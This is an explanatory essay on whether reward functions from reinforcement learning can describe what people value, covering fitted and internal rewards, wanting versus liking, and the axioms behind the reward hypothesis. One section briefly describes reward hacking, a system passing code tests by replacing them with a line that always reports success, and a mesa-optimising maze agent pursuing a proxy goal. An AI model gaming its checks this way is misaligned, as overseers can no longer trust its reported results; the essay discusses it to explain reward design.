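# Can a reward function describe what a mind values?

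## What does it mean to say that a reward function describes a mind?

A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to each situation an agent may be in, or to each action it may take there. The idea belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how an agent can learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Engineers use reward functions to train robots, game-playing programs and language models. Psychologists and neuroscientists use the same mathematics to model how people and other animals learn and choose. Some philosophers now use it to discuss what people value.

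That last use is the least settled. The programme of UMass Amherst's *The First Philosophy and Reinforcement Learning Symposium* (May 2026) lists the interpretation of "reward" among the foundations of the field that "remain underexamined". One of the speakers, the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx, asked in *Evidentialism about Reward* (2026) what, if anything, the reward function corresponds to in us.

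Suppose someone says "I enjoy good novels". We can read this as a claim that the reward function describing her gives good novels a high score. But does that function summarize what she does, or does it describe something in her head? We need some vocabulary to ask this question properly.

### States, actions, rewards and values

Reinforcement learning divides the world into an agent, which makes choices, and an environment, which is everything else. At each time step, the agent is in some state (the facts about its situation that affect what happens next), takes an action, receives a single number called the reward signal, and moves to a new state. The reward function is the rule that determines the reward for each state, action or transition.

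In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the chapter that sets out the formalism in the field's standard textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto describe a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. The robot gets a reward of 1 for each can and −3 whenever its battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue it.

An agent's policy is a rule that maps each state to an action, or to a probability for each action. The robot's policy might be to search while its battery is high and to go home and recharge when it is low. Sutton and Barto point out in their opening chapter, *Introduction*, that a policy can be a simple lookup table or involve a long search through possible plans. Either way, the policy alone is enough to determine behaviour.

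To compare policies, one has to add up rewards over time. The return is that sum, usually with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the next step, r₂ the reward for the step after it, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and as γ approaches 1, distant rewards count almost as much as near ones. Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2025) interprets the discount as an assumed chance of 1 − γ that the interaction ends at the next step.

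The value function gives the return, or total discounted reward, that an agent can expect from a state onward under a given policy. The value of an action in that state is its immediate reward plus γ times the value of the state it leads to.

Suppose now that a reader is at home with a free evening, and that these are her options:

| Where she is | What she does | Reward | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
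| At home | Watches television | 2 | The evening ends |
| At home | Goes to the bookshop | 0 | She is at the bookshop |
| At the bookshop | Buys and reads a good novel | 10 | The evening ends |

Television gives a return of 2. The trip to the bookshop gives a reward of 0 at first and 10 one step later, when she gets the novel. With a discount factor of 0.9, its return is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, so a policy that maximises return is one in which she goes to the bookshop. This choice depends partly on the discount factor, γ. The trip is worth 10γ, so a very impatient reader, with γ below 0.2, would stay in and watch television even though she scores novels five times as high.

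The example also shows that "value" has a technical meaning that differs from its everyday one. Going to the bookshop has a reward of 0, but being there has a value of 10 because a novel comes next. Sutton and Barto call rewards primary and values secondary, since a value is only a prediction of reward. They compare reward to pleasure and pain, and value to a more farsighted judgement of how pleased we are with our situation. In everyday speech, a person's values are the things she cares about. This reader cares about the novel and may not care about the shop at all. A high number in the value function is therefore not by itself a sign that a mind values something in the everyday sense.

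### Three things that "its reward function" can mean

So far we have simply stipulated the numbers 2, 0 and 10. When people speak of the reward function of an actual robot or person, they have to mean something more definite, and technical writers disagree about what. Sutton and Barto treat the computation of reward as external to the agent, even when it happens inside an animal's body, because reward defines the agent's task and the agent must not be able to alter it at will. Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021), use the reward function to represent the agent's own preferences, and they note that this departs from Sutton and Barto. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes another disagreement. Some texts treat the reward function and the reward signal as identical, while others treat the signal as limited and perhaps distorted information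 about a "true" reward function, which represents the designers' real goals.

Three distinct things are worth separate names.

The training reward is the reward function whose signal changed a system while it learned. For the soda-can robot, it is the code that returns 1 for a can and −3 for a rescue. Once the robot has stopped learning, an engineer could delete that code and the robot would still collect cans as before. Sutton and Barto distinguish a reinforcement learning problem from the methods that solve it, and they say the reward signal defines the goal of the problem. That doesn't settle whether the trained robot has the same goal.

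A fitted reward is one that an observer chooses because maximising it would reproduce the observed behaviour. A neighbour who sees the reader choose the bookshop over television, evening after evening, could write down rewards of 2, 0 and 10, with a discount factor of 0.9, and correctly predict what she will do on her next free evening. Nobody trained her with those numbers, and the neighbour has not looked inside her head. Inverse reinforcement learning automates the neighbour's job with an algorithm that takes behaviour as input and returns a reward function.

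An internal reward is a part of a mind, such as a circuit or a representation, that serves as a reward function. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* gives the example of a person who tries a new activity, finds it very pleasant and wants to do it again. If she later becomes depressed, she may find the activity unpleasant and stop wanting to do it. On this account, something in her brain scores the experience, and the score changes what she wants, whether or not anyone is recording her behaviour.

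*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) contains the closest published precedent for this division, drawn for trained neural networks. The "base objective" is the criterion that training applies. The "behavioral objective" is whatever perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover from the system's behaviour. The "mesa-objective" is the objective that the trained system itself uses to choose among outputs. The mesa-objective is narrower than internal reward, since it exists only where the system searches through options and ranks them by a criterion it explicitly represents.

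Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the need for the distinction with a bottle cap. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but its designer, not the cap, searched for a way to do so. One can still fit a trivial objective to the cap, which gives 1 for doing whatever the cap does and 0 for anything else. They remark that this objective is neither interesting nor useful to know.

### Two readings of "I enjoy good novels"

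With these terms the ambiguity in the sentence can be put exactly.

On the descriptive reading, "I enjoy good novels" is true if a reward function that scores good novels highly, compared with the speaker's other options, reproduces the pattern of her choices and motivation. The claim implies nothing about the thinking that produces this pattern.

On the realist reading, the sentence is true only if the speaker's mind contains a matching internal reward, meaning some circuit or representation that itself scores good novels highly and whose score plays the role of reward. The sentence can therefore be false even if the reward function fits her behaviour well.

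Suppose Ann and Beth would do the same thing on any free evening, whatever the circumstances. Ann imagines watching television and reading a novel, judges how much she would like each, allows for the delay and picks the novel. Beth follows a routine. If she is at home, she walks to the bookshop, and if she is at the bookshop, she buys a good novel and reads it. She doesn't compare options, and her policy is in effect the lookup table that Sutton and Barto mention. The same reward function fits both women's behavior, so on the descriptive reading the sentence is true of both or of neither. On the realist reading, it can be true of Ann and false of Beth.

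Beth's case is less clear than it looks. Perhaps a pleasure circuit taught her the routine years ago and would undo it if novels stopped pleasing her. A realist might then say that Beth does have an internal reward, one that trains her habits instead of ranking her plans. So the realist has to say which role defines the reward function, and the literature offers more than one candidate. Sotala, in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, treats human values as mental representations that encode the brain's value function, which predicts reward. The philosopher Sara Aronowitz, in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, reports that recent work points to two kinds of representation in us, one for the expected value of actions and one for the intrinsic reward of outcomes. She argues that identifying value with either kind is incomplete, and so departs from what she calls the straightforward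 view, that we decide by means of explicit value representations and that these are our values.

The two readings also run different risks. On the realist reading, whether a remark about novels is true depends on facts about the brain, and those facts may not support it. *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, a conference poster, raises two possible problems. Humans seem to use several systems to learn what is valuable, and if those systems work with different reward functions, no one has a single reward function. Reinforcement learning may also be a poor model of human choice, in which case we may have no reward functions at all. If we have none, then on the realist reading "I enjoy good novels" is false no matter who says it.

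Neither finding undermines the descriptive reading if the behaviour still fits, but the mathematics of reward functions could. The reading requires at least one reward function that reproduces what the speaker does, and the reward hypothesis (Sutton's conjecture that maximising cumulative reward captures all goals and purposes) seems to imply that one exists. But if a great many reward functions fit equally well, and some of them score novels low, it is no longer obvious what the sentence describes.

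### Why people who train AI systems ask

Reinforcement learning needs somebody to supply the reward function, and Murphy describes that person's task as encouraging the agent to behave in some desired way. His survey extends to language models, where the reward may come from an automatic check of an answer or from a second model that has learned to predict human judgements. In all these cases, the people in charge write or commission a reward function, but they want to know what the resulting system will care about. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) also treats goals that are the agent's own desires separately from goals that are its designer's desires.

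The simplest mistake is to write the wrong reward. Sutton and Barto warn that a program rewarded for capturing chess pieces might find ways to capture them even if it loses the game. *Reward Function Design* gives a modern version, in which a system earns points when its code passes automatic tests and can get a high score by replacing the tests with a line that always reports success. A system that does this is maximising its training reward, so the fault lies in the reward the engineer wrote.

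A different problem can arise even when the engineer wrote exactly what she meant. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to navigate mazes, with a training reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. Every door in the training mazes happens to be red. If the trained agent is then put in a maze where the door is blue and some other objects are red, it may go to the door, but it may equally well go, quickly and competently, to the red objects. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn identical scores in all the training mazes, so the training record favours neither. The example is hypothetical, but it requires only an unnoticed coincidence in the training data.

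Some researchers think it is a mistake even to look for the right objective. Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward shapes the computations inside an agent and does not represent a goal at all. The engineer has a problem whether or not he is right. She can read the training reward in her code, and she can fit a reward to the agent's behavior in the red-door mazes, but before she releases the agent, she wants to know where it will go when the door is blue. She might be able to predict this from the agent's internal reward, if it has one, but she did not write that reward and cannot find it in her code.

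## If "I enjoy good novels" is a claim about reward, what exactly does it claim?

Someone who says "I enjoy good novels" may mean that reading a good novel has a high reward for her, that it has a high value (it leads her to expect reward later), that it gives her pleasure, that she is disposed to choose it, or that she approves of choosing it. For most readers all five claims are true together, so nobody needs to ask which one a speaker means. The table lists readers for whom some of these claims are true and others are false.

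| Reader | Picks up the novel? | Gets pleasure from it? | Approves of reading it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A compulsive reader, who opens every new chapter of an online serial and wishes she could stop | Yes | No | No |
| A dutiful reader, who works through one classic a month because she thinks she should | Yes | No | Yes |
| A snob, stuck in a holiday cottage with a romance she would never have picked | No, if she had any alternative | Yes | No |

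In ordinary English, only the snob enjoys her novel. A good translation of the sentence should agree.

### Choice and approval

Treating the claim as one about a disposition to choose gives the wrong answer for all three readers, even though choices are what an observer uses to fit a reward function. The compulsive reader and the dutiful reader both choose novels that bore them, and the snob would not have chosen hers. Choices also depend on what people believe. In De Font-Reaulx's (2025) *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, Ben takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think that the can contains it.

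To approve of a choice is to endorse it on reflection as fitting the person one wants to be. The dutiful reader would honestly list novels among the things she values, but she doesn't enjoy them. The snob enjoys her romance novel and would leave it off her list. Approval may be a good guide to a person's values in the everyday sense, but it is a poor guide to her enjoyment. A reward function meant to represent both would have to give some novels two different scores.

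### Reward and value

The trip to the bookshop in the earlier example had a reward of 0 and a value of 9, but it would be odd to conclude from the 9 that the reader enjoys walking to shops. If she did, the walk itself would have had a positive reward. So "enjoy" describes reward, not value. Verbs like "want" can describe either, because a person can want to go to the shop purely for what she will find there. Sotala's definition, which ties human values to the brain's value function, therefore fits those verbs better than "enjoy".

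De Font-Reaulx uses a flu shot to show what goes wrong when an observer confuses reward with value. Miriam gets the shot because she wants to avoid flu and believes that vaccination will help. An inverse reinforcement learning algorithm that observes only her clinic visit might assign a positive reward to vaccination itself. That would misdescribe her psychology, since she doesn't find vaccination rewarding. It would also lose information, because no one could infer from a score for vaccination alone that she cares about avoiding flu.

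His formula for the value of an outcome o keeps the two things apart:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

Here r(o) is the intrinsic value of the outcome, which serves as the reward, and the sum runs over the further outcomes x₁, x₂, … that o makes more or less likely. Each Impact term is the value the agent expects from x if o happens minus the value she expects from x if it doesn't. Suppose that flu is worth −100 to Miriam and staying well is worth 0, and that she believes the shot will cut her risk of flu from 10% to 4%. She then expects −4 with the shot and −10 without it, so the impact is 6. If the sore arm is worth −1 to her, vaccination has a reward of −1 and a value of 5. If she were already immune to flu, the impact would be 0 and she would have no reason to get the shot.

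De Font-Reaulx also quotes the philosopher David Hume on a man who is asked why he exercises. The man replies that he wants to keep his health, and when asked why he wants health, he says that sickness is painful. If asked why he hates pain, he has no further reason to give. "Because I enjoy it" also usually ends this kind of questioning, which is one more reason to class enjoyment with reward.

The complaint about inverse reinforcement learning is perhaps a little too broad. The standard algorithms use a model of which states tend to follow which, and if that model included the link between vaccination and flu, the algorithm could assign the reward to staying well. But the model would have to match what Miriam believes about the link, and even then her visit to the clinic would be equally good evidence for a reward assigned to getting vaccinated.

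Mistaking a means for an end can have serious consequences. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) begins with Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she enjoys vegetables, her AI assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream. The paper then constructs a very small environment in which an agent that confuses means and ends does as badly as possible.

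The environment has three states. The common state has a reward of 0. The instrumental state, which is only a means, has a reward of −1. The terminal state, which is the end that the human cares about, has a large reward, M. At each step, the agent can move or stay. A move from the common state succeeds only with a small probability, ε. A move from the instrumental state always leads to the terminal state, and from there the agent returns to the common state. Its task is to maximise its average reward per step.

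Suppose M = 100 and ε = 1/100. An agent that always moves spends about 100 steps in the common state for each visit to the other two, so it earns 99 points every 102 steps, or nearly 1 per step. Now suppose someone makes one error in writing down the reward function and gives the instrumental state 5 instead of −1. Under this mistaken reward, the agent that always moves earns 105 points every 102 steps, still only about 1 per step. An agent that reaches the instrumental state and stays there earns 5 per step, so an agent that maximises the mistaken reward will stay. Under the true reward, it gets −1 per step forever, which is the worst any policy can do in this environment.

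Marklund and colleagues say that a mistaken reward r̂ conflates the true reward r with the value function V* if, apart from a change of scale or the addition of a constant,

r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV*

where β, the degree of conflation, is above 0 and at most 1. They prove that for any fixed minimum degree of conflation, however slight, an agent that maximises r̂ ends up with −1 per step once M is large enough and ε is small enough.

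They also explain how engineers could arrive at such a reward by accident. Engineers often learn a reward function from human choices between short stretches of behaviour, assuming that people compare only the rewards within each stretch. But people also consider what happens afterwards. When someone chooses between two single steps from the same starting point, she cares where each step leads. If she judges this by the value function, then with unlimited data the method returns V* plus a constant, which the engineers mistake for her reward function.

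The theorems about bad outcomes cover only this toy environment, and Marklund and colleagues think their definition of conflation is probably too strict to hold exactly in practice. Their more realistic example is a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward was high while the agent climbed, and the trained agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. An assistant that treated 9 as the reward for a trip to the bookshop could similarly take its owner there every evening and never buy her a book.

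"Reading a good novel has a high reward" is therefore a better translation than "reading a good novel has a high value". It handles the dutiful reader correctly if she reads to keep up with dinner party conversation, because her novels are then like Miriam's flu shot. But suppose she reads great books only because she thinks doing so is part of a good life. A reward function that gives novels a high score in their own right fits her choices, even though she is still bored. The compulsive reader is a harder case. She expects nothing good from the next chapter but reads it anyway, so the obvious reward function to fit to her behavior gives the chapter itself a high score.

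### Liking and wanting

A long series of experiments suggests that what drives choice is different from what makes an experience pleasant. If so, it doesn't help to equate reward with pleasure, as Sutton and Barto's comparison of the two suggests, and conclude that the compulsive reader gets no reward.

In the 1980s the dominant theory was that the brain chemical dopamine produced the pleasure of food, sex and drugs. The psychologists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson believed this at first. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes the experiments that changed their minds.

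Testing the theory requires a measure of pleasure that doesn't depend on motivation. The amount a rat eats isn't such a measure, because a rat can eat less for many reasons. In *Ingestive Classics*, Grill (2014) recalls that he and Ralph Norgren developed the taste reactivity test, published in 1978, to explain feeding effects that had been hard to analyse, for instance because the treated animals did not approach or sample food at all. In it, the experimenter puts a solution directly into the animal's mouth and watches its face. Sweet tastes make rats lick their lips, and bitter tastes make them gape. Human infants, monkeys and apes make similar faces.

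*Taste reactivity analysis of 6-hydroxydopamine-induced aphagia* (1989), one of the first studies to apply the test to dopamine, addressed the "anhedonia hypothesis" that dopamine amplifies the pleasure of a reward. If this were true, a rat without dopamine should stop licking its lips at sugar. The researchers used a neurotoxin to destroy the rats' dopamine connections. Rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in the nucleus accumbens and dorsal striatum, two regions that dopamine neurons supply, never voluntarily ate, drank or pursued any other reward. Yet they made the normal facial reactions when sugar solution entered their mouths. They could even learn a new dislike, gaping at a sweet taste after it had been paired with illness. In *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, Berridge and Robinson (1998) concluded that dopamine systems produce neither the pleasure of a reward nor the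 learning of new likes.

Much like the snob, these rats reacted with apparent pleasure to something they would never have gone to get. A reward function fitted to their choices would have assigned no value to sugar.

When researchers instead stimulated the dopamine systems of healthy rats, the animals pursued and ate more food, but their faces showed no more pleasure in it. Robinson and Berridge call the two processes "wanting" and "liking", and they use quotation marks because either can occur without a conscious feeling. *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* contrasts this kind of "wanting", an urge that depends on cues, with ordinary desire, which has a goal that the person can state. When the compulsive reader's phone buzzes with a new chapter, she may have the urge to read it without an ordinary desire to.

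Robinson and Berridge explain addiction as the result of repeated drug use making the dopamine system in vulnerable people react more strongly to drug cues, so that "wanting" grows while liking stays the same or declines. Their most striking human evidence comes from a study in which cocaine users could press one button for cocaine and another for salt water. On one day the dose was so low that it produced no detectable feeling or cardiovascular effect. The users said both buttons were worthless and often insisted they were trying both equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more.

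The same study gives some reason to doubt a proposal in *Wanting vs. Liking Revisited*, a forum post whose author admits that formal research takes a different view. The post proposes that liking is how positive reinforcement feels from the inside, which would make "I enjoy good novels" a claim about an internal reward that trains the speaker's habits. In the study, however, cocaine reinforced button presses without any pleasure that the users could report, and in a similar experiment opioid users worked for a dose of morphine that they believed was a placebo. Unless these users felt a pleasure too faint to notice, reinforcement can happen without enjoyment.

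Not everyone accepts the separation of dopamine from pleasure. Robinson and Berridge complain that leading addiction researchers, including Volkow and Koob, still write as if a loss of dopamine function dulls pleasure. Another measure of pleasure also provides contrary evidence. Rats lick sugar water in bursts, and researchers treat longer bursts as a sign of greater pleasure. *Dopamine, activation of ingestion and evaluation of response efficacy* describes several experiments in which drugs that block one type of dopamine receptor shortened the bursts. In one of them, the effect resembled that of diluting the sugar water.

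*Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* replies that a rat has to approach the spout and drink before anyone can measure its licking, so the measure picks up motivation as well as pleasure. This is plausible, but it comes close to using the facial test to justify itself. The human evidence helps because it doesn't rely on faces. Drugs that suppress dopamine reduce how much people say they want a reward, but not how much they say they like it, and Parkinson's patients, who are short of dopamine, give normal ratings to chocolate and milkshakes. However, *Dopaminergic and opioidergic regulation during anticipation and consumption* calls the human confirmation preliminary. The positive case for a separate "liking" system also rests on animal work. *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle* lists several small brain sites where local manipulations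 can increase facial "liking" reactions to sweetness.

Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge (2009), in *Dissecting components of reward*, split reward into liking, wanting and learning, which can occur separately. If they are right, it matters which component a reward function is meant to track. *Dopaminergic and opioidergic regulation during anticipation and consumption* compares wanting and liking to two concepts from the theory of economic choice: decision utility, the weight an outcome carries when somebody chooses, and experienced utility, how good the outcome feels when she gets it. A reward function fitted to choices measures decision utility, whereas "enjoy" seems to be about experienced utility.

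So the descriptive reading has a problem with the verb "enjoy". Fitting the reward function to more behaviour, including smiles, laughter and what the speaker says about the book, would give the snob's romance a high score and the compulsive reader's serial a low one. But maximising this function would no longer reproduce the two women's choices, and reproducing them was the reason for calling it a fitted reward. Predicting both their choices and their facial expressions requires two functions.

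### Enjoyment as an attitude

Some philosophers would say that this is premature, because pleasure is itself a kind of wanting. Pallies and Dietz, in *The Dilemma for Attitude Theories of Pleasure*, distinguish phenomenological theories, on which an experience is pleasant because of how it feels, from attitude theories, on which it is pleasant because the person favours it in some way. They use "attraction" as a placeholder for the relevant attitude, so on an attitude theory, getting pleasure from a cup of coffee means being attracted to drinking it. In Chris Heathwood's influential version, the person intrinsically desires some state of affairs, in a "genuine-attraction sense", and believes that it is the case.

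This theory can account for the three readers. The dutiful reader wants to read her classic, but she is not genuinely attracted to it. The compulsive reader feels an urge for the next chapter before she opens it but finds nothing attractive in it once she is reading. The snob is attracted to the page in front of her, regardless of what she would have chosen in a shop.

Part of the theory translates easily into reward. The word "intrinsically" excludes Miriam's flu shot, as does the distinction between reward and value. The belief that the desired state has come about resembles the rule that an agent collects the reward for a state only when it gets there. Some philosophers go further and identify desire itself with a role in the brain's reward learning. But a fitted reward doesn't distinguish genuine attraction from duty or compulsion, since all three move people to act.

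A reward function also lacks a natural zero. Suppose a prisoner with access to ten tedious novels always borrows the least tedious one. We can score the novels from 1 to 10 or from −10 to −1, and both scales predict the same loan, but only the second fairly describes someone who enjoys none of them. Marklund and colleagues point out more generally that adding a constant to a reward function leaves preferences between policies unchanged. A fitted reward can therefore show that she prefers one novel to another, but not whether she enjoys either, because her choices don't determine the zero point.

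Pallies and Dietz raise a different objection to attitude theories. Suppose that attraction is just a disposition to try to continue what one is doing. Amy spends a wonderful day at an amusement park. Twin Amy has exactly the same conscious experiences, but is disposed to end everything that Amy is disposed to continue. This version of the theory implies that Twin Amy's day is miserable, although it feels no different from Amy's. Pallies and Dietz find that very hard to make sense of. An attitude theorist might answer that a beer lover and a beer hater can have the same taste experience, but only one enjoys it. Pallies and Dietz reply that the two may still differ in their total experience, because the beer hater probably feels disgust.

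The attitude theorist can avoid the problem by saying that attraction always comes with a certain feeling. But then she loses her favourite argument against phenomenological theories, which is that pleasures have no feeling in common. Nobody has found an obvious sensation that the rush of a rollercoaster shares with the taste of good food, and this is as much evidence against a special feeling of attraction as against a special feeling of pleasure.

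A fitted reward resembles the version of attraction that requires no feeling, since an observer can infer it from behaviour alone. It handles variety well because a rollercoaster and a joke can both score 8 without feeling alike. But it also allows for Twin Amy. If "I enjoy good novels" is a claim only about fitted reward, it could be true of someone to whom good novels feel exactly as the classics feel to the dutiful reader. A defender of the descriptive reading can accept this and reply that the sentence is about choice and motivation, not how reading feels. That reply is reasonable for "I want to read good novels", but applying it to "I enjoy good novels" changes what most speakers mean.

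## When can preferences be written as a reward function at all?

The translations of "I enjoy good novels" into reward all assumed that some reward function fits the reader. The usual reason for expecting one is Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, from 2004. According to Sutton, "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" comes down to maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal that the agent receives over time. As Murphy notes, whether this is true depends on what counts as a goal. The hypothesis is nearly trivial if any pattern of behaviour counts. If a goal is a ranking of the ways things might go, some goals fit the hypothesis and others don't, and a theorem now separates them.

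### A reward function for any behaviour

Suppose Beth, who buys her novels by routine, gets a reward of 1 at each step where she follows her routine and 0 otherwise. Her routine is then optimal, because it earns 1 at every step and no policy can earn more.

This works for any deterministic policy, which picks a single action in each state. If the agent goes on forever, the highest possible return is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9. The agent gets this return if it always follows the policy, and less if it ever departs from it. We could fit the same kind of reward to a man who buys novels and throws them into a canal.

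We learn nothing new from such a reward. We need to know what Beth does in every state to write it down, and anyone who has it can recover her policy from it. We could have written one whatever she did. It also doesn't single out novels, because buying one and walking to the shop both score 1. The trivial objective that Hubinger and colleagues fitted to a bottle cap had the same defect.

One way to give the claim some content is to allow rewards only for outcomes. Suppose Carl can walk between his home, a café and a library, and from each of them he can go to either of the other two. He always goes from home to the café, from the café to the library, and from the library back home. The trivial reward fits him perfectly. But suppose we may reward him only for being in a place, whichever way he came. Let W(x) be the total discounted reward from arriving at x, if he does as well as possible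 from then on. For his circuit to be strictly better than the alternatives, three things must hold:

- At home he picks the café over the library, so W(café) > W(library).
- At the café he picks the library over home, so W(library) > W(home).
- At the library he picks home over the café, so W(home) > W(café).

These can't all be true. We could make the three places equally good, but then every other route would be as good as Carl's. So somebody's walks can disprove the claim that a reward for places explains them.

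In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) consider an even stricter case, in which the agent cares only about where it starts and ends. The utility of a trip is then the difference between the scores of its two endpoints, so each of Carl's round trips is worth zero.

Restricting rewards to outcomes helps only if the observer settles the list of outcomes beforehand. Otherwise, the observer could list "at the café, having just come from home" as a separate outcome and reward that.

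We could also require the reward function to be short. Suppose a town has 1,000 junctions with two exits each, and a reader always takes the shortest route to the bookshop. A list of her turns has 1,000 entries, but with a map we can work them all out from "10 for reaching the bookshop". "1 for whatever she does" looks just as short, but it doesn't tell us her turns unless we add the list. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sets of turns and only about 1,000 destinations, so hardly any sets of turns can be described as briefly as hers, and finding that hers can is a real discovery about her. However, nobody has settled how to measure the length of a goal. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) notes that description length has been largely absent from the theory so far.

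### Five axioms

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Michael Bowling and colleagues start from preferences instead of behaviour. They worry that if we define goals by behaviour, pursuing a goal may involve no more than "re-expressing the policy in a different form".

Here, a goal is a ranking of histories and lotteries over histories. A history is a sequence of observations and actions. A ≽ B means that A is at least as good as B, and A ∼ B means that they are equally good. The lottery pA + (1 − p)C gives A with probability p and C otherwise. For a history A, t·A is the same history with the step t added at the front.

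| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Completeness | Of any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good | A ≽ B or B ≽ A |
| 2. Transitivity | The ranking never goes round in a circle | If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C |
| 3. Independence | Mixing the same third prospect into both sides changes nothing | A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C, for 0 < p < 1 |
| 4. Continuity | Some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the one in the middle | If A ≽ B ≽ C, then pA + (1 − p)C ∼ B for some p |
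| 5. Temporal γ-indifference | An extra step in front of two prospects multiplies the gap between them by γ(t) | [1/(1 + γ(t))](t·A) + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))]B ∼ [1/(1 + γ(t))](t·B) + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))]A |

The first four are the axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They proved that a ranking satisfies all four if and only if some utility function u represents it, where a lottery's utility is the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

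This u scores whole histories. We can turn it into a reward function by setting the reward at each step to the amount by which that step raises the utility of the history so far. These rewards add up to u, but computing them may require remembering the whole history. The usual reward functions in reinforcement learning are Markov, meaning they depend only on the most recent step.

The fifth axiom, the one about time, closes this gap. In terms of utility, it becomes

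u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

Suppose an agent values a novel 8 points more than television, and t is a bus ride with γ(t) = 0.9. Then the agent must value a bus ride followed by a novel 7.2 points more than a bus ride followed by television. The same factor must apply to every pair of prospects. Since γ(t) lies between 0 and 1, a bus ride can narrow or close a gap in value but can't reverse a preference. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh use a simpler axiom, memorylessness, under which the past doesn't affect how the agent ranks possible futures. Bowling and colleagues prove that, given the first four axioms, memorylessness is equivalent to their fifth if γ(t) may also be greater than 1.

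Now let B be the empty history, with a utility of 0, and let r(t) be the utility of the step t by itself. The equation becomes

u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A)

This is the usual rule for adding up discounted rewards, except that the discount can differ from step to step. The theorem is that a ranking satisfies the five axioms if and only if it can be represented by a Markov reward r and a discount γ(t) of this kind. The discount is therefore part of the agent's preferences, so a modeller can't choose it for convenience. The ranking also determines r up to scale, but an observer who sees only behaviour has much less information than the full ranking.

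Real people violate these axioms. Someone might prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow, but also prefer $110 in 101 days to $100 in 100 days. Delaying both options by 100 days reverses her preference, which the fifth axiom forbids. Bowling and colleagues respond to evidence of human irrationality by distinguishing a goal from the behaviour that emerges in its pursuit. This response works well for an engineer who wants to know whether a goal can be expressed as a reward. It is less helpful for the descriptive reading of "I enjoy good novels", where the only evidence is the speaker's choices and motivation. An observer who wants to fit a reward to an irrational person also has to model her mistakes.

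### A weekend that no reward function fits

Even reasonable preferences can break the fifth axiom. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) examine whether a Markov reward function can convey a task to a learning agent. The task may be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of sequences of states and actions. For each kind of task, they found examples that no Markov reward function can express.

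Their simplest example can be described with novels. A reader chooses a crime novel or a romance on Saturday, and again on Sunday. She wants a different genre each day, in either order. Her choice on Saturday doesn't affect what comes next, so on Sunday the state is just "Sunday" and both genres are available. Let a and b be the rewards for crime and romance on Saturday, and c and d the rewards for crime and romance on Sunday.

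| Saturday | Sunday | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Crime | Romance | a + γd |
| Romance | Crime | b + γc |
| Crime | Crime | a + γc |
| Romance | Romance | b + γd |

The returns of the two mixed plans add up to a + b + γ(c + d), and so do the returns of the two repeated plans. If both mixed plans were better than both repeated plans, the first sum would be larger than the second. The sums are equal, so no choice of a, b, c, d and γ gives the ranking she wants. The mixed plans can't even tie for first place unless the repeated plans tie with them. If each mixed plan is worth M and no plan is worth more, the repeated plans must also total 2M, so each of them is worth M too.

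This breaks the fifth axiom. After crime on Saturday she prefers romance on Sunday, and after romance she prefers crime. So whatever her ranking of the Sunday novels taken alone, at least one of the Saturday novels must reverse it.

To test how often this happens, Abel and colleagues generated small random environments, typically with four states and three actions, and tested 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each condition. In nearly every condition, no reward function could express some of the sets, and failures became more common as the acceptable policies grew less alike. They caution that such trends may depend on the environments they used. The experiment shows that failures are common among possible tasks, but they need not be common among human ones, since few people want anything as arbitrary as a random set of policies.

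The same paper gives an efficient algorithm that, for any finite environment, finds a suitable reward function or reports that none exists. But a task can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments without having a single one that works in all of them. For example, a neighbour might fit one reward function to what the reader does in town and another to what she does on holiday, but find no single function that fits both.

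Another of their examples involves a state the agent never reaches. Suppose someone wants to be the kind of person who would return a lost wallet, though she will never come across one. Two policies that differ only in what she would do with the wallet lead to the same experiences, so every reward function gives them the same return. Bowling and colleagues define goals as rankings of what happens, which excludes such preferences. This definition is reasonable for engineering, but it leaves out part of what people ordinarily mean by having values.

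### Adding memory

The standard fix for the weekend example is to add the missing information to the state. We replace "Sunday" with two states, "Sunday after crime" and "Sunday after romance", and give a reward of 1 for changing genre on Sunday and 0 for everything else. The mixed plans now have a return of γ, and the repeated plans have a return of 0.

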